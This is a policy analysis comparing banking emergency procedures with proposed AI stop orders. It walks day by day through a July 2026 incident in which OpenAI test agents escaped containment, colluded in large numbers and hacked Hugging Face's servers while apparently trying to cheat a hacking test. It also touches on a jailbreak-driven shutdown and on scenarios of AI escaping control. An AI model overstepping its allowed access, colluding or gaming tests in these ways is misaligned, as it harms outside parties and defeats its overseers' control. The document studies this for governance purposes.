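Who pays evaluators and who chooses them are further problems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled funding system exists. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits may use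 their own funding, but they still need the company's permission to enter.

Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed the wider criticism, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. Federal law protects bank employees who report possible violations to a banking regulator, so bank staff have a clearer idea of when they are protected.

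For an emergency determination, however, the biggest gap is that METR works under an agreement with Anthropic, whereas an examiner works for the government. Officials can read METR's reports, with any redactions, once they are published, but they would have no examiner of their own to call if an emergency arose on a Saturday night.

### Independent verification organizations

The FRONTIER Act would partly close that gap. It would require each of the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the organization would continually assess whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and could see unredacted records at any time.

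The summary does not specify who pays the organization. Since the developer would "retain" it, the developer would presumably choose it and pay its fees, much as companies do with financial auditors.

| | Bank examiners | Embedded evaluators | Verification organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A government agency | The company | Apparently the developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | The agency, in some cases from fees on banks | The company, or the evaluator itself | Apparently the developer |
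| Access | A legal right to the bank's records | Whatever the company agrees to | A legal right to unredacted records |
| Who hears about a danger | Officials who can act on it | The company, then the public | The Secretary, if the danger is imminent |

The organizations would have nearly as much access as bank examiners but less independence. The choice of organization probably affects independence more than the payment does. Some bank regulators are funded by fees from the banks they examine, but a bank cannot pick its examiners or refuse to let them in.

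Suppose there are three licensed organizations, and for a certain danger the strictest would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time, the next 80 percent and the most lenient 50 percent. The chance of an alarm would be about 73 percent if the government assigned one at random, but 50 percent if the developer picked the most lenient. The bill tries to limit this problem through licensing, a ban on material misrepresentations and yearly GAO reports on whether the organizations are independent of the industry. Letting the Under Secretary assign organizations to developers would address it more directly.

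Independent supervisors are not always firm. The Fed's examiners had no financial reason to be lenient with Silicon Valley Bank, but they were still reluctant to overturn a recent rating.

The 72-hour limit is also long for an emergency. An organization that reached its conclusion at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have until 6 p.m. on Monday to tell the Secretary. In 2023, officials had closed two banks and protected their depositors by Sunday evening. A conscientious evaluator would call at once, but the deadline is for those who would not. One or two hours would be a better limit when a model is already causing harm.

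Many developers would have no such organization, because the requirement covers only those with more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against any other frontier developer, and might then have to judge an unfamiliar company within days, as the Fed did with AIG. Smaller developers would still have to report critical safety incidents, and those with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue would undergo a yearly audit.

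A referral requires an imminent catastrophe, which excludes problems like those that supervisors left unresolved at Silicon Valley Bank, where none of the 31 findings concerned a disaster expected within days. Congress could require verification organizations to send the Under Secretary a list of unresolved findings every quarter. Once a serious finding had been open for six months, the Under Secretary would have to order a repair, restrict the model or explain in writing why neither was necessary. Under a similar rule, the bank's supervisors would have had to make a decision about its November 2021 liquidity findings in May 2022, ten months before the run. Evaluators might respond by recording fewer serious findings, so the Under Secretary would need staff to check a sample of their work.

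## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test case

OpenAI's staff also saw warnings and underestimated them. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The published accounts include enough dates to examine what an emergency procedure could have done on each day.

### What happened

OpenAI's August 26 technical report describes two early alerts. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after another alert, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the faults it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

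The attack on Hugging Face's main systems ran from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access in several parts of the network. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions.

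Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know which. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it probably wasn't trying to stop the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had told the police, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents were still breaking into OpenAI's research systems.

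An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 the two companies compared evidence and found that it matched, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, though it found and stopped one more version on July 29. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model responsible.

The known harm was small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat on their test.

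Hugging Face's logs support the dates of the attack, but most of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators had six days on its premises and studied only the period from June 26 to July 13. Rep. Casar's office criticized these limits in a letter.

### Two procedures, day by day

What follows is a reconstruction. The dates come from the record, but neither procedure was available in July 2026, and the officials' choices are guesses.

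Two procedures can be applied to the attack. The first, modeled on the systemic risk exception, would require written recommendations from both the Secretary of Homeland Security and a technical panel, and the Secretary of Commerce would then decide after consulting the President. They would have to find that leaving the danger to the developer and the police would have serious adverse effects on public safety or the economy, and that an order would reduce those effects. The second is the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which the Secretary of Commerce could sign alone. Applying it here assumes that the bill was already law and that the models were above its training threshold, although public accounts do not establish that they were.

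| Date | Who knew what | Was either test met? | Who could have signed? | What could an order have stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal server | Probably not | Nobody, unless OpenAI reported it | The whole attack |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face found an intruder; OpenAI had noticed nothing | Arguably, with full information | Nobody, because no official knew | The rest of the attack |
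| July 16 | The public knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose | Impossible to say without a model | Nobody, with any confidence | Agents still active inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face knew the source | Arguably | Commerce, if OpenAI called | Tests that OpenAI was already stopping |
| July 21 | Everybody knew the source | Arguably | Commerce at once, all three keys by about July 23 | Other use of the research models |
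| July 25 | OpenAI had stopped the main model | Probably not | Commerce or all three keys | A restart |

Both procedures would first stall for lack of information. The bill would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident", including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the discovery on July 5 counted, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face's main systems. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI might have regarded the incident as only a hacking test that had spilled over. The executives in charge of the response did not yet understand how extensively the agents were cooperating.

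The report would also have gone to the Under Secretary for AI Security, who must review it but has no deadline. The penalty for reporting late is at most $1 million a day, a tenth of the maximum for defying an emergency order.

Hugging Face, the victim, could also have filed a report, because the bill lets members of the public do so. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so Hugging Face's warning could have gone unread.

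A provisional order has to name a developer and a model, and on July 16 it was hard to identify either. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or one that anybody could download. A three-key law that copied the 1991 wording of the systemic risk exception might allow a broader order, since officials in 2008 read that wording as covering the whole banking industry. Under such a law, officials could perhaps have told every developer to pause its hacking tests, which would, by luck, have stopped the agents inside OpenAI.

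An order based on that guess could have hurt the defenders. Hugging Face was using GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, to analyze the attack after commercial models had refused because the material looked malicious. A hasty restriction on downloadable models might have stopped Hugging Face from using it.

### Was there a catastrophic risk?

By July 21 the Secretary of Commerce could name a developer and a model. The events fit the bill's description of a dangerous act, because agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The harm was far below the bill's thresholds, but the test concerns what a model might do next, so low damage so far does not determine whether the model meets it.

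The case for signing was that the agents had broken into a well-defended company within days, and that a similar attack on a hospital network or a payments company could do far more damage. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

The case against an emergency order was that the agents were trying to get test answers, and OpenAI had already stopped the test. Anyone supporting an order would have had to explain how the same model, still in OpenAI's hands, might soon cause a billion dollars of damage. I think a Secretary could have defended either decision on July 21. By July 25, with the model locked away, an order would have been hard to justify.

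Skipping the usual notice to OpenAI would have been hard to justify, because the attack had ended eight days earlier. OpenAI could have used the notice period to finish the shutdown it had begun, and then argued that no imminent risk remained.

An order served on July 21 would still have turned a voluntary shutdown into a legal duty for up to 45 days, until September 4, and set conditions for restarting. The Secretary would also have faced the question of how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI was selling to the public. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to it. The Secretary could have barred OpenAI from testing that model with reduced safeguards while letting customers continue to use it.

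The three-key determination would have been harder to make, because its signatories would have had to find that OpenAI's own response was inadequate. They could have cited the alerts in June and early July, after which OpenAI let testing continue or resume. But if they had moved as fast as the banking agencies did in 2023, they would have finished around July 23, and OpenAI reported that the family of models was shut down by that day.

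They would also have relied mostly on OpenAI's account, so having several signatures would have protected less against error. The White House's technology adviser had been briefed by July 23, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The outside investigators first arrived at OpenAI on July 29. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking the company for a briefing. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that what policymakers learned depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

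### If officials had known sooner

If OpenAI had recognized the attack when agents first ran code on a Hugging Face server, at about 16:00 UTC on July 11, and had called the Commerce Department, the Secretary could have served a provisional order that evening, before most of the agents stopped. Collecting three signatures at the 2023 pace would have taken until about 16:00 on July 13, after Hugging Face's record of the attack ends at 14:14 that day.

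If officials had known the source on July 16, it would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but they could have stopped the agents inside OpenAI three or four days earlier. The legal case for certifying an emergency would also have been stronger than on July 21, because nobody had yet contained the agents.

A Secretary who knew on July 5 would have had time to prevent the attack, but the case for an order was weakest then. No outsider had been harmed, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the fault, so the Secretary would probably not have found a catastrophic risk. The report might still have helped if it had led an official to ask why OpenAI was ready to resume the tests, though OpenAI resumed them a day before the report was due.

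Earlier attribution would therefore change the result for the provisional order if it came during the attack, but would barely change it for the three-key determination. It also seems to have been possible. By July 20, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, and the companies had been in touch since July 17. If officials could require every large developer to check its systems against a victim's evidence within a day, they might have found the source by that weekend. The bill gives the Under Secretary a similar but slower power to order extra assessments of the largest developers after a critical safety incident, but these are meant to examine a developer's safety measures, not to find an attacker.

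### If the attack had continued

Suppose the agents had still been inside Hugging Face on July 20, with all other facts unchanged. The risk would clearly have been present, and the Secretary could have skipped the notice period because waiting would have let the damage grow.

The size of the harm would still matter. If the attack had caused $100 million of damage a day from July 11, the total would have reached $1 billion on July 20 and passed the bill's threshold the next day. At $10 million a day, the total would not have reached $1 billion until October 18, and the Secretary would have had to argue that nobody could stop the agents before then. The three-key test has no fixed damage threshold, so its signatories could have acted on a smaller loss.

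A continuing attack makes both legal tests easier to meet, but an order might not have changed what happened. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop its own agents and began doing so soon after it started to investigate. An order would matter only if the developer refused, moved slowly or disagreed about the danger, for example because stopping the model would interrupt a profitable service.

### If anyone could download the model

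The procedures fail most clearly if the attacker is using a model whose weights are public. If an unknown person had downloaded such a model and was running the agents on rented computers, identifying the model would not identify the attacker, and the model's developer could not switch off that copy.

A provisional order could make the developer stop distributing the model. Under the U.S. House text, it would also bind anyone who knew about the order and acted together with the developer. That might include a website hosting the downloads, so Hugging Face could have had to remove the model that was attacking it. But the order would probably not bind someone who already had a copy and had no connection to the developer.

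The three-key determination would do better in one respect, because its signatories could not honestly sign an order that had no effect on the attacker. They would avoid issuing a useless order, but the attack on Hugging Face would continue.

This version may not be far off, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The attacker's weak point would be the rented computers. A cloud company could close the accounts within minutes of identifying them, but the FRONTIER Act does not let the Secretary order an unconnected cloud company to do so. A three-key law would allow such an order only if Congress included it among the powers the signatures authorize.

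## Does the comparison between finance and AI hold?

The argument for copying the financial procedures makes four claims:

1. Some AI dangers will develop faster than Congress can pass a law.
2. The financial procedures have let officials act quickly and still answer for what they did.
3. Congress can copy the features responsible for this.
4. The differences between a bank run and a dangerous AI system do not defeat the copy.

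All four have to be roughly right for the argument to work, and each faces a serious objection.

### Is Congress too slow?

The attack on Hugging Face's main systems lasted about two days. Congress, by contrast, worked on AI for much of 2026, but senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that Congress is unprepared and should quickly set up a bipartisan commission, like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could help design an emergency law, but it could not respond to an attack.

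IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* is more optimistic about how fast governments can move. One of its examples is the International Energy Agency, but governments didn't create the agency until November 1974, more than a year after the oil embargo began. Even the $700 billion bank rescue of 2008 took Congress about two weeks.

The executive branch is much faster, and it has already stopped an AI model in an evening without a new law. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company, in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.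 Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company described the method as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had found the jailbreak. Most of what is public about the danger comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look small.

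The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days of talks. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Speed alone is a weak reason to create a new power, because officials will act quickly with whatever law they can find. A better reason is that a law written for the purpose could require them to explain their decisions. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

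### Have the financial procedures been fast and accountable?

Officials have acted quickly under the systemic risk exception and Section 13(3), but FSOC has been slow, even at the job Congress gave it for calm times. It would therefore be the wrong model for an AI law meant to gain speed. In June 2013, nearly three years after the Dodd-Frank Act, FSOC had still not designated a nonbank company under Section 113. Cornelius Hurley, a banking professor quoted in Insurance Journal (2013), thought officials should have found any truly menacing firms much sooner. Saguato (2022), in *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, blames "architectural vulnerabilities" in the way the country oversees financial stability.

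The record on accountability is also mixed. Officials announced rescues that the Treasury Secretary never signed, and the Fed never showed that Lehman's collateral was too small. New Consensus complains more broadly that the 2023 guarantee was a public subsidy for venture capital and technology firms. It adds that regulators usually sell a failed bank to a larger one, so each crisis leaves fewer and bigger banks. Its main example, the sale of First Republic to JPMorgan Chase, did not involve the systemic risk exception. Even so, officials could justify every decision separately while the industry as a whole became harder to rescue, and signatures and audits would not catch this because they check one decision at a time.

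The financial procedures compare well with what happened to Anthropic. In March 2023, two boards voted, staff wrote down six grounds for acting, the Treasury Secretary signed, and GAO later examined the file. In June 2026, Anthropic had to work out the government's concern from conversations. The financial record supports the modest claim that officials can act within a weekend and still leave evidence that others can check, but it does not show that they will decide wisely.

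### Lending cash and stopping a model

Congress can copy a legal test, a list of signatories and a duty to report simply by writing them into a statute. The institutions that make these provisions work are harder to copy, and the remedy is the hardest.

A central bank can lend a sound bank enough cash within hours to end a run. A stop order works less directly. Compliance can be just as quick when one American company controls the model, as when Anthropic's shutdown took effect on the evening of the order. But if other models really could find the same software flaws, an attacker could have switched to one of them.

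The British think tank Chatham House notes that governing AI may require technical tools that do not yet exist at scale. It wants developers to build in two of them. A circuit breaker would block a model's output if the output met a dangerous condition, such as solving the main problem in a biological attack. A kill switch would shut down or pause the system.

One way to find out whether a shutdown works is to practice it. Hughes, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, a newspaper column published in Arabic, suggests copying the Fed's stress tests, in which the largest banks must show each year that they could survive a severe recession. An AI company would have to show that its staff could override or switch off a system that had taken control of something like a power grid. As with the banks, the company would not see the scenario beforehand. Officials would then know before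 an emergency how well a shutdown order was likely to work, though it would still be a less reliable remedy than cash.

Officials would also need a reliable way to judge the danger. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that there is no settled science for assessing the most capable models. Tests quickly become too easy, reports leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a model can change after testing. The paper recommends certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one moment. An emergency certification is a judgment about one moment, so its signatories should probably state how confident they are.

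Independence is also difficult to copy. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favors a commission of about five members, protected from political pressure. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that the Constitution still allows Congress to create one. If Congress cannot, he suggests that the President publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would embarrass the President.

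### Restraining a company that objects

In 2023 the government used systemic-risk determinations to give uninsured depositors money they wanted, whereas a stop order against an AI company would take income from a company that may think officials are wrong. Such a power gives the company a reason to hide problems, and officials could use it to win unrelated concessions.

The June order shows how that could happen. The dispute began with one jailbreak but ended with Anthropic agreeing to work with the government on future models as well. Those commitments may be sensible, but a company whose best products are switched off cannot easily refuse them, and the public cannot tell which conditions officials needed for safety. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring each order to state the conditions for lifting it.

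But financial regulators also restrain unwilling companies. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank before anybody rescued its depositors. FSOC designated MetLife against its wishes, and the FDIC could take over a resisting financial company after a 24-hour court hearing. These procedures are better models for a stop order than the systemic risk exception, because Congress designed them for companies that might object. The difference between willing and unwilling recipients is therefore a good reason to copy the notice, hearing and court provisions of those other laws, rather than to ignore finance altogether.

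### An exception without a rule

The systemic risk exception suspends the least-cost rule, which applies to every other bank failure. That rule gives officials a baseline to compare their proposal with and to return to afterward. AI has no such baseline, because no general federal rule sets the conditions for releasing a model. If Congress passed only an emergency power, officials might start using it for routine AI regulation.

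This seems to have begun in June 2026. While the controls on Anthropic were in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI replied that it did not want this process to become the long-term default.

The companies' complaints about improvised decisions led to plans for a standing rule. Claims Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

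Critics doubt that a self-regulatory body would be enough. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts one only as part of the system. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that pay their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for credit ratings before 2008. They also point out that FINRA has never had to guard findings that were national security secrets.

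Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the largest AI developers as companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. (This Ball is a technology policy writer, not the economist who studied Lehman.) They think AI is more like banking than medicine, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They argue that a widely used AI system could easily pose "systemic risks similar to those of large financial institutions".

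A rule based on developers' spending would also make a training threshold less important. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 training operations. The spending rule would have covered OpenAI anyway.

AI lacks a normal rule, but Congress could fix this weakness by passing the rule and the exception together, as it did for banks in 1991. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by combining everyday duties with emergency orders. Passing only the emergency section would create the problem described above.

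### Harm that nobody can repay

Borrowers repaid the Fed's 2008 emergency loans with interest, and the FDIC charges other banks to recover its losses, but money cannot undo the harm an engineered disease does to its victims. A system that does most of its checking afterward is therefore weaker for AI, since an audit cannot reverse the harm it finds. Irreversible harm also makes missing an emergency worse, which is a reason to act earlier and on weaker evidence.

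How early an emergency order is justified depends on how well it works. The order is worthwhile when p × e × H is greater than C, where p is the chance of the disaster, e is the share of the danger that the order removes, H is the cost of the disaster, and C is the cost of the order. For example, an order that costs $500 million and removes half of the danger of a $100 billion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. Against a $1 billion disaster, the same order would break even only if the disaster were certain.

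If copies of the model already existed elsewhere, so that the order removed only a twentieth of the danger, the chance of the $100 billion disaster would have to be above 10 percent to justify the order. Many people would object to putting a price on lives, and officials would have to guess every number. But the calculation shows that the size of a possible harm cannot justify an order that would do nothing to prevent it.

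The contrast with finance is also weaker than it looks. People who lose their jobs or homes in a banking crisis do not recover the lost years, even if the Fed makes a profit. Switching off a model can also cause permanent harm if a hospital depends on it.

### Models that officials cannot reach

A determination can make money available to any bank that will take it. A stop order works only against someone who controls the model and has to obey American law. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warn that the government's ability to respond may be "significantly undermined" once somebody has leaked or stolen a model's weights. They examine three emergencies:

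- an AI system speeds up its own development and escapes its developer's control
- a foreign attacker steals the weights of a powerful model
- users find a way around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons

A stop order could work in the first case if it came before the system copied itself elsewhere. It would do almost nothing in the second. In the third, it would cut off users who reach the model through its developer, as happened in June 2026, although the concern then was hacking.

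Models built abroad pose the same problem. Claims Journal reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which competes with more expensive American systems. The Commerce Department could not order Moonshot to switch it off. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the model "concerning" and blamed American efforts to require government approval. A domestic stop order could therefore weaken American companies without removing the danger.

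International agreement would help, but Chatham House thinks binding global rules on autonomous systems are decades away at best. It suggests drafting agreements in advance. For example, a US-led draft amendment to phase down certain refrigerant gases was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

The comparison fails here if an AI certification only lets officials stop the model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act authorizes only restrictions on a frontier model, but Congress could add other powers. A certification could release money for emergency repairs, or let officials require cloud companies to close an attacker's accounts. Payments to victims would be more like a financial rescue than a stop order is, because the recipients would want them and officials would not need to identify the attacker first.

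### Who has proposed what

An FSOC-like council for AI could help close gaps between agencies. Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that some observers blamed gaps between regulators for the weak response to the dangers before 2008. An AI emergency could similarly fall between Commerce, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. FSOC itself is not filling that gap. U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* says its discussions are about how financial firms use AI.

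The closest published equivalent is New Consensus's proposed Technology Stability Oversight Council. Its members would include the heads of the Treasury, the FTC, the communications regulator, the federal cybersecurity agency and a new agency that would take over failed companies. The council would name "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" based on their size, their links to other firms and how hard they would be to replace.

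| Proposal | What it borrows | Emergency finding |
|---|---|---|
| New Consensus | FSOC and the FDIC | None about dangerous models; the new agency acts when a company is failing |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Regulation of companies instead of products | None |
| The Hassabis and Bessent plans | FINRA | None reported |
| Hughes | Bank examiners and stress tests | None |
| Chatham House | Crisis planning in several fields, including finance | Powers that start automatically when a trigger is met |
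| Wasil and colleagues | Nuclear inspectors and emergency drills | "Red lines" that start a response plan |

The first four proposals would mostly build the supervision that AI lacks. Chatham House comes closest to proposing an emergency determination. It wants governments to be able to demand data and impose temporary restrictions, constrained by courts and strict transparency. But if judging whether a trigger has been met requires discretion, someone must make that decision, and Chatham House does not name the officials who would.

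Wasil and colleagues focus on how officials would learn of the danger. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees do not know whom in the government to call, so the paper recommends a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with employees and a dedicated emergency unit. These measures would help under any of the proposals, because officials must learn of an emergency before they can certify it.

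Others reject the emergency framing. Cato fears false alarms, and IPS Journal objects that September's UN Security Council meeting on AI left out harm to jobs, equality and mental health, which can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. IPS Journal still wants governments to act fast, and supports mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency. Emergency powers would do little about harm to jobs, equality and mental health, which happens slowly and needs ordinary laws.

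The systemic risk exception requires recommendations from two separate bodies, a determination by a third official and an independent audit afterward. No published proposal appears to apply this procedure to AI. The closest provision in a bill is Section 8, which requires one signature.
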